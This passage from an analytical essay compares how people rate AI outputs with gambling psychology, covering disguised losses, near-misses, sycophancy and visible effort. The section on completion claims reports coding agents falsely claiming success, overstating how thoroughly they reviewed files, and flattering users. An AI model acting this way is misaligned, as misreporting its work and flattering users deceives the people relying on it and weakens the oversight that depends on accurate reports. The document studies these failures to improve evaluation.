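A supporting argument raised the ratings of wrong answers by almost half a point and lowered the ratings of right ones, so the gap between them nearly halved. In signal detection terms, the arguments mainly reduced sensitivity, the evaluators' ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The average rating across all answers hardly changed, so a developer who tracked only that average would have missed the problem.

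Palta and colleagues have a reasonable explanation for the fall in right answers. When someone argues that an obvious fact is plausible, the listener may wonder why it needed arguing and conclude that it is only plausible.

The comparison is not fully randomised, because the ratings without arguments came from an earlier study with different raters. Also, for one of the two question sets, the shift caused by supporting arguments was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.069).

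The results also differ from those of Palod and colleagues, whose participants became somewhat better at telling right science answers from wrong ones when they saw an argument for the answer. Those participants could hardly tell the difference without one, while Palta's raters were already good at common sense. An argument may give a rater who knows little something to check, but lead a rater who knows the subject to doubt a sound first impression. This is a guess, since nobody has tested the two kinds of rater on the same questions.

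Explanations can also make people think they understand more than they do. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted how a model would answer follow-up questions. When they saw the model's explanations, their confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. The participants weren't rating answers, but raters who felt similarly confident might check less.

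A rater can learn something about an answer from the content of its explanation. Gor and colleagues measured 57 features of the AI systems' explanations and tested how well each one alone separated right answers from wrong ones, and explanations that players followed from those they didn't. The features that best separated right answers from wrong ones were a good understanding of the question (76%) and coherent reasoning (72%), both as assessed by a language model. Players' choices were more closely associated with the presence of quotations (70%) and surface similarity (66%). Only one feature was among the top six for both: whether the explanation tied the answer to specific evidence in the question. Players abandoned a wrong answer 12% more often when the explanation cited such evidence.

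The researchers did not vary the explanations at random, so the quotations may not have caused the choices. Teams also did well overall. They were right on 43% of their first guesses and 82% of their final answers, and when they started out right, they switched to a wrong AI answer only 1.7% of the time. Unlike most raters, they kept finding out who was right. When the two AI systems disagreed, teams picked the right one more often over the rounds, rising from 27% to 75% of cases. Between questions, teams could also stop an AI teammate from answering on its own, and eight of the nine gained points by doing so.

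Players were vulnerable to agreement from an AI system. When one of the two systems repeated the team's own wrong answer, players failed to adopt the other system's correct answer 64.5% of the time.

### Flattery

Agreement is part of what researchers call sycophancy, a model's tendency to side with users, praise them and avoid contradicting them. A rater cannot tell from praise whether an answer is right, so flattery is less informative than any signal discussed so far.

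Sycophancy can raise ratings. In the two experiments of *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), one with hypothetical chats and one with live ones, people rated sycophantic answers 9% higher in quality than non-sycophantic ones. They also said they were 13% more likely to use the model again for similar questions. The evidence is stronger because both experiments gave the same result and people rated quality rather than enjoyment. But the two kinds of answer differed in advice as well as tone, and personal advice has no answer key to show which ratings were false approvals.

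In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared different levels of flattery using four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. They instructed an "objective" version to put accuracy above agreement, a mildly sycophantic version to support the user, though it could still raise concerns, and a strongly sycophantic version to agree even at the expense of the facts. The fourth version received no instructions. They randomly assigned 200 people to one of the four versions to discuss three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard.

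People rated the objective version lower than the model without instructions by about 0.8 points out of 5 for respect, 0.6 for satisfaction and 0.5 for trust. These differences are large, given that most averages were around 4. But neither sycophantic version did better than the model without instructions, which already agreed with users' stated views in 72% to 80% of cases on three standard tests.

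In a separate test, a simulated user repeatedly pressed the model to accept a wrong answer. The objective version was still right at the end on 82% of questions, the model without instructions on 60%, and the strongly sycophantic version on 9%. Yet people in the study did not rate the sycophantic version detectably lower than the model without instructions. They never saw the test answers, though, and the policy questions they discussed had no correct answer. The result shows that ratings can fail to reflect a model's reliability, but not that anyone approved a false statement.

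It is also unclear what people disliked about the objective version. The instructions changed both its manner and its willingness to disagree, so people might have liked a polite version more even if it disagreed just as often. In a second study, 198 people got feedback from the same four versions on emails they had written. An AI grader that did not know which version had helped found no detectable difference in the quality of the final emails, so the objective version was no more useful, at least for this simple task.

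Other evidence suggests that raters mark down heavy flattery. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) presented people with answers about personal and workplace conflicts at five levels, from critical to extremely sycophantic. They rated neutral or affirming answers higher than critical ones, but their ratings fell at the two most sycophantic levels. They also rated the affirming answers warmest. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' rewritten pairs, where the prompt asked for agreeable language that was "not over the top", people chose the flattering version only about half the time.

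The studies are fairly consistent with each other if raters mostly dislike criticism. Raters score a critical answer lower than an ordinary one, but adding praise to an already agreeable answer raises its score little. For a developer, the more worrying error may be that raters mark down correct but unwelcome answers. This would lower the hit rate, but a test that counted only false approvals would miss it.

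### Visible effort

AI products often show signs of work, such as words appearing one after another, a "thinking" message or a pause. Business researchers use the term "labour illusion" for people's tendency to value a service more when they can see the work behind it. According to *Worth the Wait?* (2026), Buell and Norton's 2011 experiments found that this effect depended on the display rather than the amount of work.

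*Worth the Wait?* found something similar for chatbots. Answers that appeared gradually did better than answers that appeared all at once, but a longer wait for a gradual answer brought no further benefit. The length of the wait affected whether users asked again after getting an answer, but not which answers they voted for. The gradual display may have helped because it looked like effort or because it suited the pace of reading, and the data fit both explanations.

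Smaller studies suggest that people interpret delay as thought. In *Watching AI Think* (2026), users of a chatbot that displayed its thinking described the wait as time spent working on a better suggestion, and some said they trusted the suggestion more. *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) varied how long people waited for an answer. Participants took delay as a sign of thoughtfulness, and moderate pauses may have made answers seem more useful. But at 20 seconds, some lost patience or doubted the system, and one wondered whether the internet connection had failed.

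A pause that an experimenter or designer adds carries no information about the answer. Real computing time might, since a model that works longer on a hard problem may do better, but the user sees the same spinning icon in both cases. On present evidence, visible effort influences ratings only weakly, and most of the support for this effect comes from users' reports of their impressions.

### Claims that the work is done

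Coding agents, which edit files and run commands on their own, usually finish with a report. Many users read the report but not the code, so "all tests pass, task complete" could influence them more than any winning sound. The more often an agent writes this after failing, the weaker it is as evidence of success.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) measured how often agents claimed success when they had failed, using two benchmarks that compare an agent's claims with the actual state of the system. Agents claimed success in only 3% of their failures on one set of telecom support tasks, but in 45% to 48% on other support tasks. The share was 75.8% among coding agents that gave an explicit status on tasks in a simulated set of apps.

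An agent's report of success can be good evidence or nearly worthless, depending on how often the agent claims success when it has failed. Suppose that an agent completes half its tasks and always reports success when it does. If it also claims success in 3% of its failures, its reports of success are right 97% of the time, and a rater could sensibly rely on them. If it claims success in 45% of its failures, they are right 69% of the time. At 75.8%, they are right only 57% of the time, barely better than the 50% the rater could assume without reading them.

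Agents' judgments of their own experiments vary just as much in reliability. On a speed-contest benchmark in *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026), agents' claims that a change had improved the result were somewhat informative, although agents made them several times more often than they were true. On another benchmark, about chip design, experiments that agents called improvements beat the best earlier result no more often than experiments they had said nothing about.

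False reports are common in real work too. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 reports from real conversations between developers and agents against the agents' own records. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of the reports. In a separate collection of 339 claims that agents had retracted after a user objected, 69% overstated what the work had achieved.

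Many of these claims came with real evidence of success. One agent merged a set of changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done", but it had sent the work to the wrong place. The user noticed only because the original request still showed conflicts. A rater who saw the 225 passing tests would have had good reason to approve, so this kind of error is harder to catch than a claim made without evidence. On average, sorting out a disputed claim took 4.3 more messages from the user and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time, though half the cases took under six minutes.

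Agents can also overstate how thoroughly they have checked something. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents asked to review a set of files left at least one required file entirely unread in 68% of runs. Depending on the model, 59% to 96% of these incomplete runs ended in a misleading report that either claimed a full review or did not mention the gap. In runs with such overclaims, agents were also more likely to miss defects that the researchers had planted.

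An admission of failure seems much more reliable than a claim of success. *AgentSWE* (2026) compared agents' final reports with the records of their work and found nine reports that the records contradicted, all of which claimed completion. The records contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure. With only 21 cases, the true error rate for admissions could still be as high as about 13%, but the difference makes sense because an agent has little to gain from falsely admitting failure. Raters who mark an agent down for admitting that it didn't finish are penalising the more informative kind of report.

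This evidence shows that completion claims are often false, but not that they win approval. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) provides the best test of whether they do, covering 21 agent set-ups and 100 software problems. A judge saw the agent's code change alone, the change with the agent's own final message, or the change with a message the same agent had written about a different problem. Tests had already established which changes worked. The design closely resembles the sound experiment, with the code in place of the payout and the message in place of the jingle.

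Adding the agent's own message to code that failed its tests made no detectable difference to how often the three judges accepted the code. Their acceptance rates changed by −1.5, −0.5 and +0.6 percentage points, and all three margins of error included zero. The largest increase consistent with the data was 3.5 points. However, the judges were language models. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, AI judges seemed to rely on confident closing language when assessing support conversations, where a judge has to work out from the dialogue whether anything changed. A judge that can read the code may need the message less.

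There seems to be no equivalent experiment on how a "task complete" message affects human raters' approval. People who read and run the code might ignore the message, as the AI judges did. Those with ten minutes and no tests are in a position more like the slot machine player's.

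## Partial returns: when a useful fragment hides a net loss

A partial return has some value, unlike a jingle or a "task complete" message, which adds nothing to the result it accompanies. A slot machine pays out real money, and half-working code may contain functions worth keeping. A rater who sees some good in such an output is right about that and errs only by ignoring the money or time spent to get it.

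### How extra lines produce extra "wins"

*The maximum rewards at the minimum price* (Harrigan, Dixon and colleagues, 2011) illustrates the arithmetic with a hypothetical slot machine that has three reels, 36 equally likely outcomes and five lines. The player can bet one credit on each line. Three apples on a line pay 2 credits, three bananas pay 4 and three cherries pay 25. Each line pays out on 4 of the 36 outcomes and returns 33 credits in total, or 91.7% of the 36 credits bet on it.

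A player who bets on one line gets a payout on 4 spins in 36. All four are real wins, because even apples return 2 credits for a stake of 1. Betting on all five lines raises the number of spins with a payout to 18 in 36, but each spin now costs 5 credits. The player loses 3 credits when only apples pay and 1 when only bananas pay, so only 5 of the 18 payouts are real wins. The machine still returns 91.7% of the money staked, but because the stake is five times as large, the player loses 15 credits over the 36 spins instead of 3.

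The researchers then played a real machine, Money Storm, for 5,000 spins on one line and 5,000 on twenty, betting one credit per line. Some of the figures below are calculated from their counts.

| | One line | Twenty lines |
|---|---|---|
| Spins with any payout | 15.4% | 47.8% |
| Real wins | 15.4% | 18.2% |
| Losses disguised as wins | 0% | 29.7% |
| Share of stakes returned | 90.5% | 90.5% |
| Credits lost over 5,000 spins | 475 | 9,496 |

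The machine celebrated about three times as often on twenty lines, and almost all of the increase came from spins that lost money.

Many players bet the minimum on the maximum number of lines. Harrigan and colleagues suggest that these players may enjoy frequent rewards or having some control over the game. Players may also want to avoid seeing a winning combination land on a line they didn't buy. None of these motives requires players to misjudge the result, so the popularity of many-line betting is weak evidence that they do.

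Partial returns can also happen outside slot machines, to anyone who splits a stake over several chances. In *Investigating Outcome Types and Betting Strategies in Roulette*, King-Parker and Sharman (2026) simulated a strategy that puts 35 credits on the numbers 19 to 36, 13 on the middle dozen and 2 on zero. If the ball lands on 15, the player gets back 39 of the 50 credits staked.

### How players classify partial returns

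For their 2010 skin-conductance experiment, Dixon and colleagues recruited 46 students who had not played slot machines in a casino in the past year. The students bet $3.75 on every spin of Lobstermania, spread over 15 lines, for two 15-minute sessions. They waited about six seconds after each result so the researchers could measure their response. On average, 15.6% of spins were wins and 17.1% were disguised losses.

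Participants responded similarly to wins and disguised losses, and more strongly to both than to full losses. They may have been responding to the celebration rather than the money. Later results are mixed. In their review, Barton and colleagues describe one study in which the response grew with the payout and another that found no effect of disguised losses.

Asking players is more direct. In *Misinterpreting 'winning' in multiline slot machine games*, Jensen, Dixon and colleagues (2013) had 47 novices play 200 spins on a real machine and then estimate how often they had won. Those who had more disguised losses gave higher estimates. In a second session, the novices thought aloud and labelled each result. Graydon (2017), in *The Player and The Machine*, reports that 82.5% of them called the disguised losses wins, and 61% did so without expressing any doubt, such as "I think it is a win".

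Graydon's own experiment isolates the number of partial returns better because it kept the stake the same. In both games, 55 students bet 9 credits a spin for 200 spins, won 19 times and got back 90% of their stakes. They had 4 disguised losses when they bet on three lines and 46 when they spread the 9 credits over nine lines.

Before playing, 29 of the students watched an animation, less than four minutes long, explaining that such spins lose money. The other 26 watched one about an unrelated feature of slot machines. In practice spins, 16 of those 26 classified the disguised losses as gains, but none of the informed students did. After the game with 46 disguised losses, the uninformed students estimated an average of 46 wins and the informed students 24. Counting every celebrated spin as a win would have given an estimate of 65.

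Both groups saw the counters for the stake and the payout, so displaying the information was not enough. A short explanation of what to compare solved the problem without spoiling the game, since the two groups rated their enjoyment about the same. The explanation's success is encouraging for anyone who trains raters, although a player who knows the rule needs only one subtraction to apply it.

More partial returns don't always mean more misjudgement. Graydon describes an experiment with two commercial machines, one with disguised losses on 18% of spins and the other on 30%. Players overestimated their wins on both, but by more on the machine with fewer disguised losses. She suggests that players notice when a machine signals wins almost constantly while their balance falls. People who use an AI tool every day might likewise notice that its half-useful answers keep making them late.

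In the 2018 game-choice experiment, Graydon and colleagues tested whether partial returns make a game more attractive. They put four games on one screen and let 33 students divide 100 spins among them. Each game was designed with 19 real wins per 100 spins. Two games returned 115% of the stakes and two returned 85%. In each pair, one game also had 14 disguised losses. The students then chose one game to continue with.

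| Share of stakes returned | Chose the game with disguised losses | Chose the game without them |
|---|---|---|
| 115% | 58% | 24% |
| 85% | 15% | 3% |

The preference for disguised losses was statistically significant only between the two games that made money. On a scale from 0 to 100, the students also rated the game with disguised losses higher in that pair, 75 to 53. Between the two losing games, they rated the one with disguised losses lower, 30 to 41, though that difference just missed the researchers' threshold for significance.

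The games also differed in the size of their real wins, which makes the result harder to interpret. To keep the total return equal, the researchers had to make the real wins larger in the games without disguised losses, so the students were choosing between frequent small payouts and rarer large ones. The students could also distribute their spins as they liked, so some may have played a game too few times to find out whether it made money.

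If the pattern extends to AI, partly useful answers would add most to the appeal of a tool already worth using and do little for one that plainly wastes time. This evidence is only suggestive, because it comes from an experiment with 33 students and a slot machine.

### Partial returns without the celebration

The experiments so far paired partial returns with celebratory effects, so none of them shows the effect of the money alone. For *Am I Winning or Losing?* (2023), Chen, Eben and colleagues, psychologists at Ghent University, built an online scratch-card game with no winning sounds or animations. The player turned over three cards. In the first two experiments, three matching cards paid five times the stake, two matching cards paid half of it, and three different cards paid nothing. The researchers timed how long the player waited before pressing a key to confirm the result, because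 people tend to move on more quickly after a worse result.

In the first experiment, 98 players paused for an average of 699 milliseconds after wins, 563 after partial returns and 473 after full losses. They evidently treated partial returns as something between a win and a full loss. The game's two stakes, 10 points and 2, allow a more telling comparison. Players paused 106 milliseconds longer after staking 10 and getting 5 back than after staking 2 and getting nothing, as if losing 5 points were better than losing 2.

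Two matching cards also look closer to a win than three different ones. To account for this, Chen and colleagues used an earlier experiment in which two matching cards paid nothing. Players in that experiment paused 35 milliseconds longer after two matching cards than after no match. The difference was 90 milliseconds when two matching cards returned half the stake. The resemblance to a win therefore explains some of the effect, but the money returned seems to explain more. With the same adjustment, the pause after the 5-point loss was still 82 milliseconds longer than after the 2-point loss.

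A second experiment, with 104 players, gave wins and partial returns the same payout. Players paused longer after a win (10 points for a stake of 2) than after a partial return (10 points for a stake of 20). They might have taken the stake into account, or they might have noticed only that the win showed three matching cards and the partial return showed two.

The third experiment separated these explanations. It had 250 players and comparisons planned in advance. Players had to press a key once for every 10 pence they staked, which was meant to make the cost harder to ignore. The table shows how much longer they paused after the first result than after the second. A minus sign means a shorter pause.

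| First result | Second result | Before confirming | Before starting the next game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two matching: stake 30p, get 20p | Two matching: stake 10p, get 20p | +21 ms | −50 ms |
| Two matching: stake 10p, get 20p | Three matching: stake 10p, get 20p | −59 ms | −43 ms |
| Two matching: stake 30p, get 20p | Two matching: stake 10p, get nothing | +26 ms | −8 ms |
| Two matching: stake 30p, get 20p | Three matching: stake 10p, get 20p | −39 ms | −93 ms |

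In the top row, the cards and the payout are the same, but one player has lost 10 pence and the other has gained 10. Players did not confirm the loss any faster than the gain, and the data were almost four times as likely if there was no difference as if there was one. In the second row, only the cards differ, yet players clearly paused longer after three matching cards. Chen and colleagues conclude that people first judge a result by its rank among the game's possible results, and use the cards as a guide to that rank.

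The third row compares a partial return with a full loss of the same 10 pence. The difference before confirming was small and inconclusive, so the evidence that getting something back improves a result is weaker here than in the first two experiments. The difference was reliable only among players who could correctly recall the payouts afterwards, and the researchers had not planned that analysis.

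The stake did matter by the time players started the next game. They moved on 50 milliseconds faster after losing 10 pence than after gaining 10, and they treated the partial return like a full loss of the same size. This analysis, also unplanned, suggests that players may neglect the stake only briefly, at least when something reminds them of the cost.

These experiments suggest that people can overlook the stake without any celebration, but mistaking a partial return for a full win may require one. Without sounds and animations, players used the cards to tell partial returns from the top result. Slot machine players often don't make this distinction. Graydon describes a study in which gamblers received 2 credits in either a one-line game, where this was a gain, or a twenty-line game, where it meant a loss of 18. They paused for about as long after both. Perhaps the celebration hides how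 the outcomes rank, since a real win and a disguised loss look and sound much the same. But Chen and colleagues never added a celebration to their own game, so this explanation rests on comparing different games and players.

Their measure is also indirect, because nobody asked the players whether they had won. The players used points or pence that the researchers had given them, and in the first two experiments everyone finished well ahead. People who risk their own money may watch the stake more closely.

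Chen and colleagues discuss a case that resembles AI use, in which a student puts effort into an exam and then receives a grade. They expect the student to take the effort into account because it is so noticeable. A user who has spent an hour repairing code may do the same. But a user who clicks thumbs-up as soon as the answer appears has not yet checked or repaired it, so they have little effort to notice.

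### The net value of an AI output

The net value of an AI output can be measured in minutes. It is the time the user would have needed to produce the usable part without AI, minus the time spent checking and repairing the output.

Suppose that an AI system supplies a piece of code that would have taken the user 40 minutes to write. The user spends 15 minutes checking it and 35 minutes repairing it:

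40 − 15 − 35 = −10

The user spent 50 minutes to get working code that saved 40, a net loss of 10 minutes. That is a return of 80%, lower than the return on the slot machine Money Storm.

Anything the AI left out entirely does not belong in this sum, because the user would have had to write it anyway. If the whole job takes 60 minutes by hand and 70 with the AI's help, and the AI left out 20 minutes of work, both totals include those 20 minutes, so they don't affect the 10-minute loss. Time spent writing the request belongs in the sum, as does time spent waiting if the user could not do anything else meanwhile.

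The loss is easy to miss partly because each decision along the way can be sensible. Once the user has spent 15 minutes checking the output, repairing it would take another 35 minutes and writing the code from scratch would take 40, so the user should keep the output. A company that logs which outputs its users keep would record this as a success, and the user might well remember it as one.

A paid rater sees even less of the time lost to checking and repairs. If the rater spends 15 minutes checking the code but never has to repair it, the output seems to save 25 minutes. If the rater also skips the check, it seems to save the full 40.

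This output took the user 10 minutes, whereas an obviously broken one would have taken two minutes to reject. Most people would still rate this output higher because some of it works. That would be the same error as preferring a 5-point loss with some points back to a 2-point loss with nothing back. A plausible fragment can take up more of the user's time than an obvious failure because the user has to examine it closely to find out what is wrong.

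A single loss does not show that the tool is a bad choice. An output that needs no repair saves this user 40 − 15 = 25 minutes. If every other output loses 10 minutes, the user breaks even when two in seven outputs need no repair, and saves time when more do. Unlike a slot machine, an AI tool can give back more than the user puts in over the long run, depending on the tool, the task and the user.

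### Developers who misjudged their time

People check and repair AI output in many small steps, and they may not keep an accurate count of them. The best-known evidence that AI users can misjudge their time is METR's trial from early 2025, in which developers thought AI had made them 20% faster when their tasks had taken 19% longer. According to the programmer Simon Willison, METR recruited 16 experienced open-source developers, who brought tasks from their own projects, and randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Most of the 246 tasks were meant to take an hour or two. The developers mainly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, according to *AI coding tools and productivity*, a summary of controlled studies.

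The confidence interval for the slowdown ran from 2% to 39%. If the developers meant that AI had cut their time by a fifth, they thought a task that takes 100 minutes without AI had taken them 80 minutes with it, when it had taken 119.

The slowdown finding is now out of date. METR's later estimates, from a follow-up that began in August 2025, pointed to a speedup. Dubach reports in *93% of developers use AI coding tools. Productivity hasn't moved* that the follow-up included 57 developers and more than 800 tasks.

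The follow-up probably missed many of the cases in which AI helps most. Besides the developers who held back tasks, a growing number refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have changed who took part. In its explanation, reposted in Conffab's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, METR adds that the time records were unreliable for developers who ran several AI agents at once. METR thought it likely, based on conversations with participants, that developers were gaining more from AI in early 2026 than a year before, according to a passage quoted in Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower* (2026).

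A disguised loss is one possible explanation for the misjudgement in the 2025 trial. The developers may have remembered the code they received and forgotten the time they spent fixing it. Or they may have found the work less tiring, or not noticed how long they waited for answers. To tell these explanations apart, an experiment would need to vary how much of each output was usable, hold the total time constant, and then ask the developers how long they had taken.

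### Whether long answers offer more to approve

A long answer with many parts resembles a slot machine bet on many lines. Each part gives the reader another chance to find something useful but also takes time to check.

Suppose an AI system suggests ways to fix a fault. Each suggestion has a 20% chance of being useful, independently of the others. A useful suggestion saves the user 10 minutes, and checking any suggestion takes 3 minutes.

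| | One suggestion | Ten suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that at least one is useful | 20% | 89% |
| Average time saved by useful suggestions | 2 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Time spent checking | 3 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Average net value | −1 minute | −10 minutes |

As with Harrigan's lines, the payback is the same in both columns, at 67%. The user of the longer answer finds something useful more than four times as often but loses ten times as much time. With ten suggestions, about 57% of answers contain something useful but still take more time than they save, and only 12% save time overall. If users approve any answer that helped them with something, they will approve most of the answers that take more time than they save.

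The result depends on whether a suggestion saves more time on average than it takes to check. If a useful suggestion saved 20 minutes instead of 10, each suggestion would save an average of 1 minute after checking, and ten would be better than one. With the original 10-minute saving, stopping at the first useful suggestion would reduce the average loss from 10 minutes to about 4.5, but the user would still lose time on average.

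The suggestions in a real answer are also less varied than ten independent ones. On Money Storm, a single line paid out 15.4% of the time. Twenty independent lines with those odds would have paid something on 96% of spins, but the real figure was 47.8%, because the lines share symbols and tend to win or lose together. Similarly, all ten suggestions in an AI answer may be useless if they rest on the same misreading of the question.

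From the slot machine research, we can only predict that raters reward extra parts. The studies of raters found mixed results on length and a strong preference for structured answers, which could mean that raters want more useful parts rather than more words. Raters could also simply like lists. The studies can't distinguish between these explanations because they did not measure how many parts of an answer were useful.

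To test whether the number of recommendations affects approval, researchers could give raters two answers with the same useful content and faults, and about the same length and checking time. One answer would present the content as a single recommendation and the other as several. If raters approved the second version more often, the number of recommendations would be affecting their judgement. If they approved both equally, the appeal of long answers would probably lie in their content or formatting.

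### When partial credit is deserved

Raters are often right to give an incomplete output some credit. Getting 40 cents back from a 90-cent slot machine bet is better than getting nothing. Similarly, an AI output that does half the job is better than one that does none, provided both take the same effort to check and repair. Raters go wrong when they fully approve the partial output or ignore that it took more effort to check and repair.

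The value of a partly correct answer also depends on whether its correct parts are useful on their own. If three of ten suggested restaurants have closed, the other seven suggestions are still just as useful, and a phone call is enough to check each one. A mathematical proof with one false step in twenty may prove nothing, so a rater who counts the correct steps and gives it 19 out of 20 may badly overrate it. Code usually falls somewhere between these two cases.

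The same output can deserve different ratings from different people. In the worked example, if checking and repair still take 50 minutes, a user who would have needed 90 minutes to write the usable code saves 40, while an expert who could have written it in 20 loses 30. Before calling a favorable rating a false approval, a developer must decide which user the output was for.

Partial credit is easiest to justify when the agent says what it left out. If it finishes eight functions out of ten and names the missing two, the user knows where to look, but if it reports that all ten are finished, the user has to find the gaps. Suppose that naming the gaps cuts the checking time in the worked example from 15 minutes to 3, and that the repair still takes 35 minutes. The user then saves 2 minutes with the same code instead of losing 10.

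## Near-misses: why almost-right outputs may raise use more than ratings

Unlike a partial return, a near-miss pays nothing, and the player can usually see that. Someone who gets two cherries and a lemon knows they lost. Gambling researchers have therefore mostly asked whether near-misses keep people playing, and less often whether players mistake them for wins.

The AI equivalent is an output the user recognises as wrong but close, such as a program that works until it crashes on the last step. An error the user doesn't notice is a different problem, because it can directly lead the user to approve a wrong output. Studies of how well people detect errors are more relevant to that problem than studies of near-misses.

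### Where the claim came from

The psychologist B. F. Skinner proposed in 1953 that almost hitting the jackpot on a slot machine makes people more likely to play again, at no cost to the machine's owner. He explained this by conditional reinforcement, in which something that accompanies a reward becomes rewarding itself. If three cherries come with money, players might also start to find two cherries somewhat rewarding.

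Pisklak, Yong and Spetch (2019), in *The Near-Miss Effect in Slot Machines*, reviewed the experiments that followed and added three of their own. They point out that learning theory has changed since Skinner. Most researchers now think that a signal becomes rewarding when it predicts a reward, but a near-miss on a slot machine does not make the next spin more likely to win.

In 1967 Strickland and Grote tested high school students on a slot machine. Some saw the winning symbols more often on the earlier reels, which produced more near-misses. More of these students kept playing when given the chance to stop, but those who continued played about as long as those in the other group. Reid tried to repeat the result in 1986, once with cards and once with a simulated slot machine, and found no significant effect either time.

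The best-known figures come from Kassinove and Schare's 2001 experiment. Participants played 50 spins for money on a simulated four-reel machine, with near-misses on 15%, 30% or 45% of spins, depending on the group. Then the wins and near-misses stopped, and participants could keep playing as long as they liked. The 15% group made an average of 5.88 further responses, the 30% group 10.26 and the 45% group 6.66. Kassinove and Schare suggested that near-misses at 15% were too rare for players to associate them with winning, and that at 45% they came up so often without a win that the association faded. King-Parker and Sharman still present the 30% result as established.

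Pisklak and colleagues doubt Kassinove and Schare's result, partly for statistical reasons. When wins stop, most people quit soon, but a few play on for a long time and can raise a group's average. In the 30% group, the standard deviation was 11.47, larger than the average. If the data had followed a bell curve with those values, about 19% of players would have made fewer than zero responses, which is impossible (Pisklak and colleagues say about 25%). The real data must therefore have been lopsided, and Kassinove and Schare used tests that can mislead with such data.

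The design is also puzzling because the final phase had no near-misses, and if near-misses reward play, they should do so while they are appearing. When Kassinove and Schare asked participants whether they would be willing to come back and play again, the three groups did not differ.

Attempts to repeat the result have mostly failed. Ghezzi and colleagues ran three experiments, and the rate of near-misses affected persistence in only one, where the most effective rate was 66%. MacLin and colleagues found that people played longest at a near-miss rate of 45% and shortest at 15%, but the difference was not statistically significant. A study of 36 casino players at electronic roulette terminals found no sign that near-misses increased the number of bets or the time spent playing.

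In one study with an apparently strong result, people played longer because near-misses predicted wins. Côté and colleagues gave people 48 plays on a video lottery machine, with 12 near-misses and 9 wins, and then stopped the wins. People who continued to see near-misses played significantly longer than people who did not. In the first 48 plays, a near-miss had come just before every win, so a near-miss meant a 75% chance of winning on the next play and any other result meant no chance. The players therefore had good reason to continue after a near-miss, unlike players of an ordinary slot machine.

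### Tests on pigeons and students

Pisklak and colleagues designed experiments to remove such clues. In the first, eight pigeons pecked a white circle, and three other circles then lit up from left to right. Three red circles meant food. In a near-miss, only the first two were red, so food remained possible until the end. In a far miss, only the last two were red, so the bird had already lost when the first circle appeared. After many sessions in which a fifth of the pecks won food, the researchers stopped the food and replaced the wins with either near-misses or far misses.

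The pigeons pecked an average of 613 times with extra near-misses and 784 times with extra far misses. In a second version, which used blue circles for the non-matching positions, the averages were 678 and 573. The two differences are in opposite directions, and either could easily be due to chance.

The human version used 296 psychology students. Each play cost 5 cents and a fifth of plays won 40 cents, so a student gained about 3 cents per play on average. After 300 plays the wins stopped. By then 118 students had taken their money and left, and near-misses had no significant effect on how long the remaining 178 continued. The data were about 2.4 times as likely if near-misses had no effect than if they had one, which is only weak evidence that the effect is absent.

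The third experiment raises doubts about this kind of test. Pigeons learned that one colour came before food and another did not, and they directed about 99% of their pecks at the food colour, even though pecking it had no effect. Yet once the food stopped, the birds did not persist any longer when that colour followed 80% of their responses than when it followed 20%. Pisklak and colleagues conclude that persistence after rewards stop is an unreliable way to detect a rewarding signal. If they are right, their first two experiments could have missed a real effect.

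Near-misses and far misses in these experiments both show two winning symbols out of three, so comparing them tests only whether the order of the symbols matters. The experiments did not compare near-misses with losses that look nothing like a win.

### Wanting to continue and liking the result

The 2017 review by Barton and colleagues gives more support to near-misses than Pisklak and colleagues do, largely because it covers more than persistence.

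| What researchers measured | Studies | Effect of near-misses |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation to play on | 9 | Affected in all nine |
| Emotional response | 9 | Less pleasant or less rewarding in six, no different from other losses in two, more pleasant in one |
| Perception of winning | 4 | Players reported more wins in two, and treated near-misses as closer to wins than losses in two |
| Amount or length of play | 6 | Longer in three, no effect in three |
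| Size of the next bet | 3 | Larger in one, smaller in one, no effect in one |

Barton and colleagues say in their discussion that four studies found that players overestimated winning, but their results section supports this for only two. Of the three studies that found longer play, one is by Kassinove and Schare and another is by Côté and colleagues. The evidence that near-misses make people want to continue is therefore much stronger than the evidence that near-misses make people play longer.

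Stange and Dixon (2020), in *Scratch Card Near-Miss Outcomes Increase the Urge to Gamble*, measured both the urge to gamble and actual gambling after a near-miss. They gave 137 students two free scratch cards. Everyone won $5 on the first card, and the second ended in either a near-miss for the top prize or an ordinary loss. The students rated their urge to gamble from 0 to 100 and could then spend the $5 on a third card. The average urge was 35 after a near-miss and 26 after an ordinary loss, but 16% bought a card after a near-miss, compared with 21% after an ordinary loss. The researchers had predicted, before the study, that near-misses would lead to more purchases, and had registered their predictions. The study is too small to rule out an increase of up to about 8 percentage points, and no student saw more than one near-miss.

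Cheaper decisions may be easier to influence. In an earlier version of the experiment, a third card cost only $2 of the $5, and 31% of students bought one, compared with 18% in the later study. Near-misses did not significantly raise purchases in the earlier version either, but students who felt a stronger urge after a near-miss were more likely to buy. This link disappeared when the price went up. Asking an AI model to try again usually costs even less than $2, so an urge could have more influence on that decision.

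*The near-miss effect in online slot machine gambling* (Palmer, Ferrari and Clark, 2024) provides the strongest recent evidence that near-misses affect behaviour. It reports a series of preregistered experiments, each with about 150 to 170 people, in which a third of spins were near-misses. People had a stronger desire to continue after a near-miss than after a complete miss, and they started the next spin sooner and bet more on it. None of the experiments measured how long people played overall.

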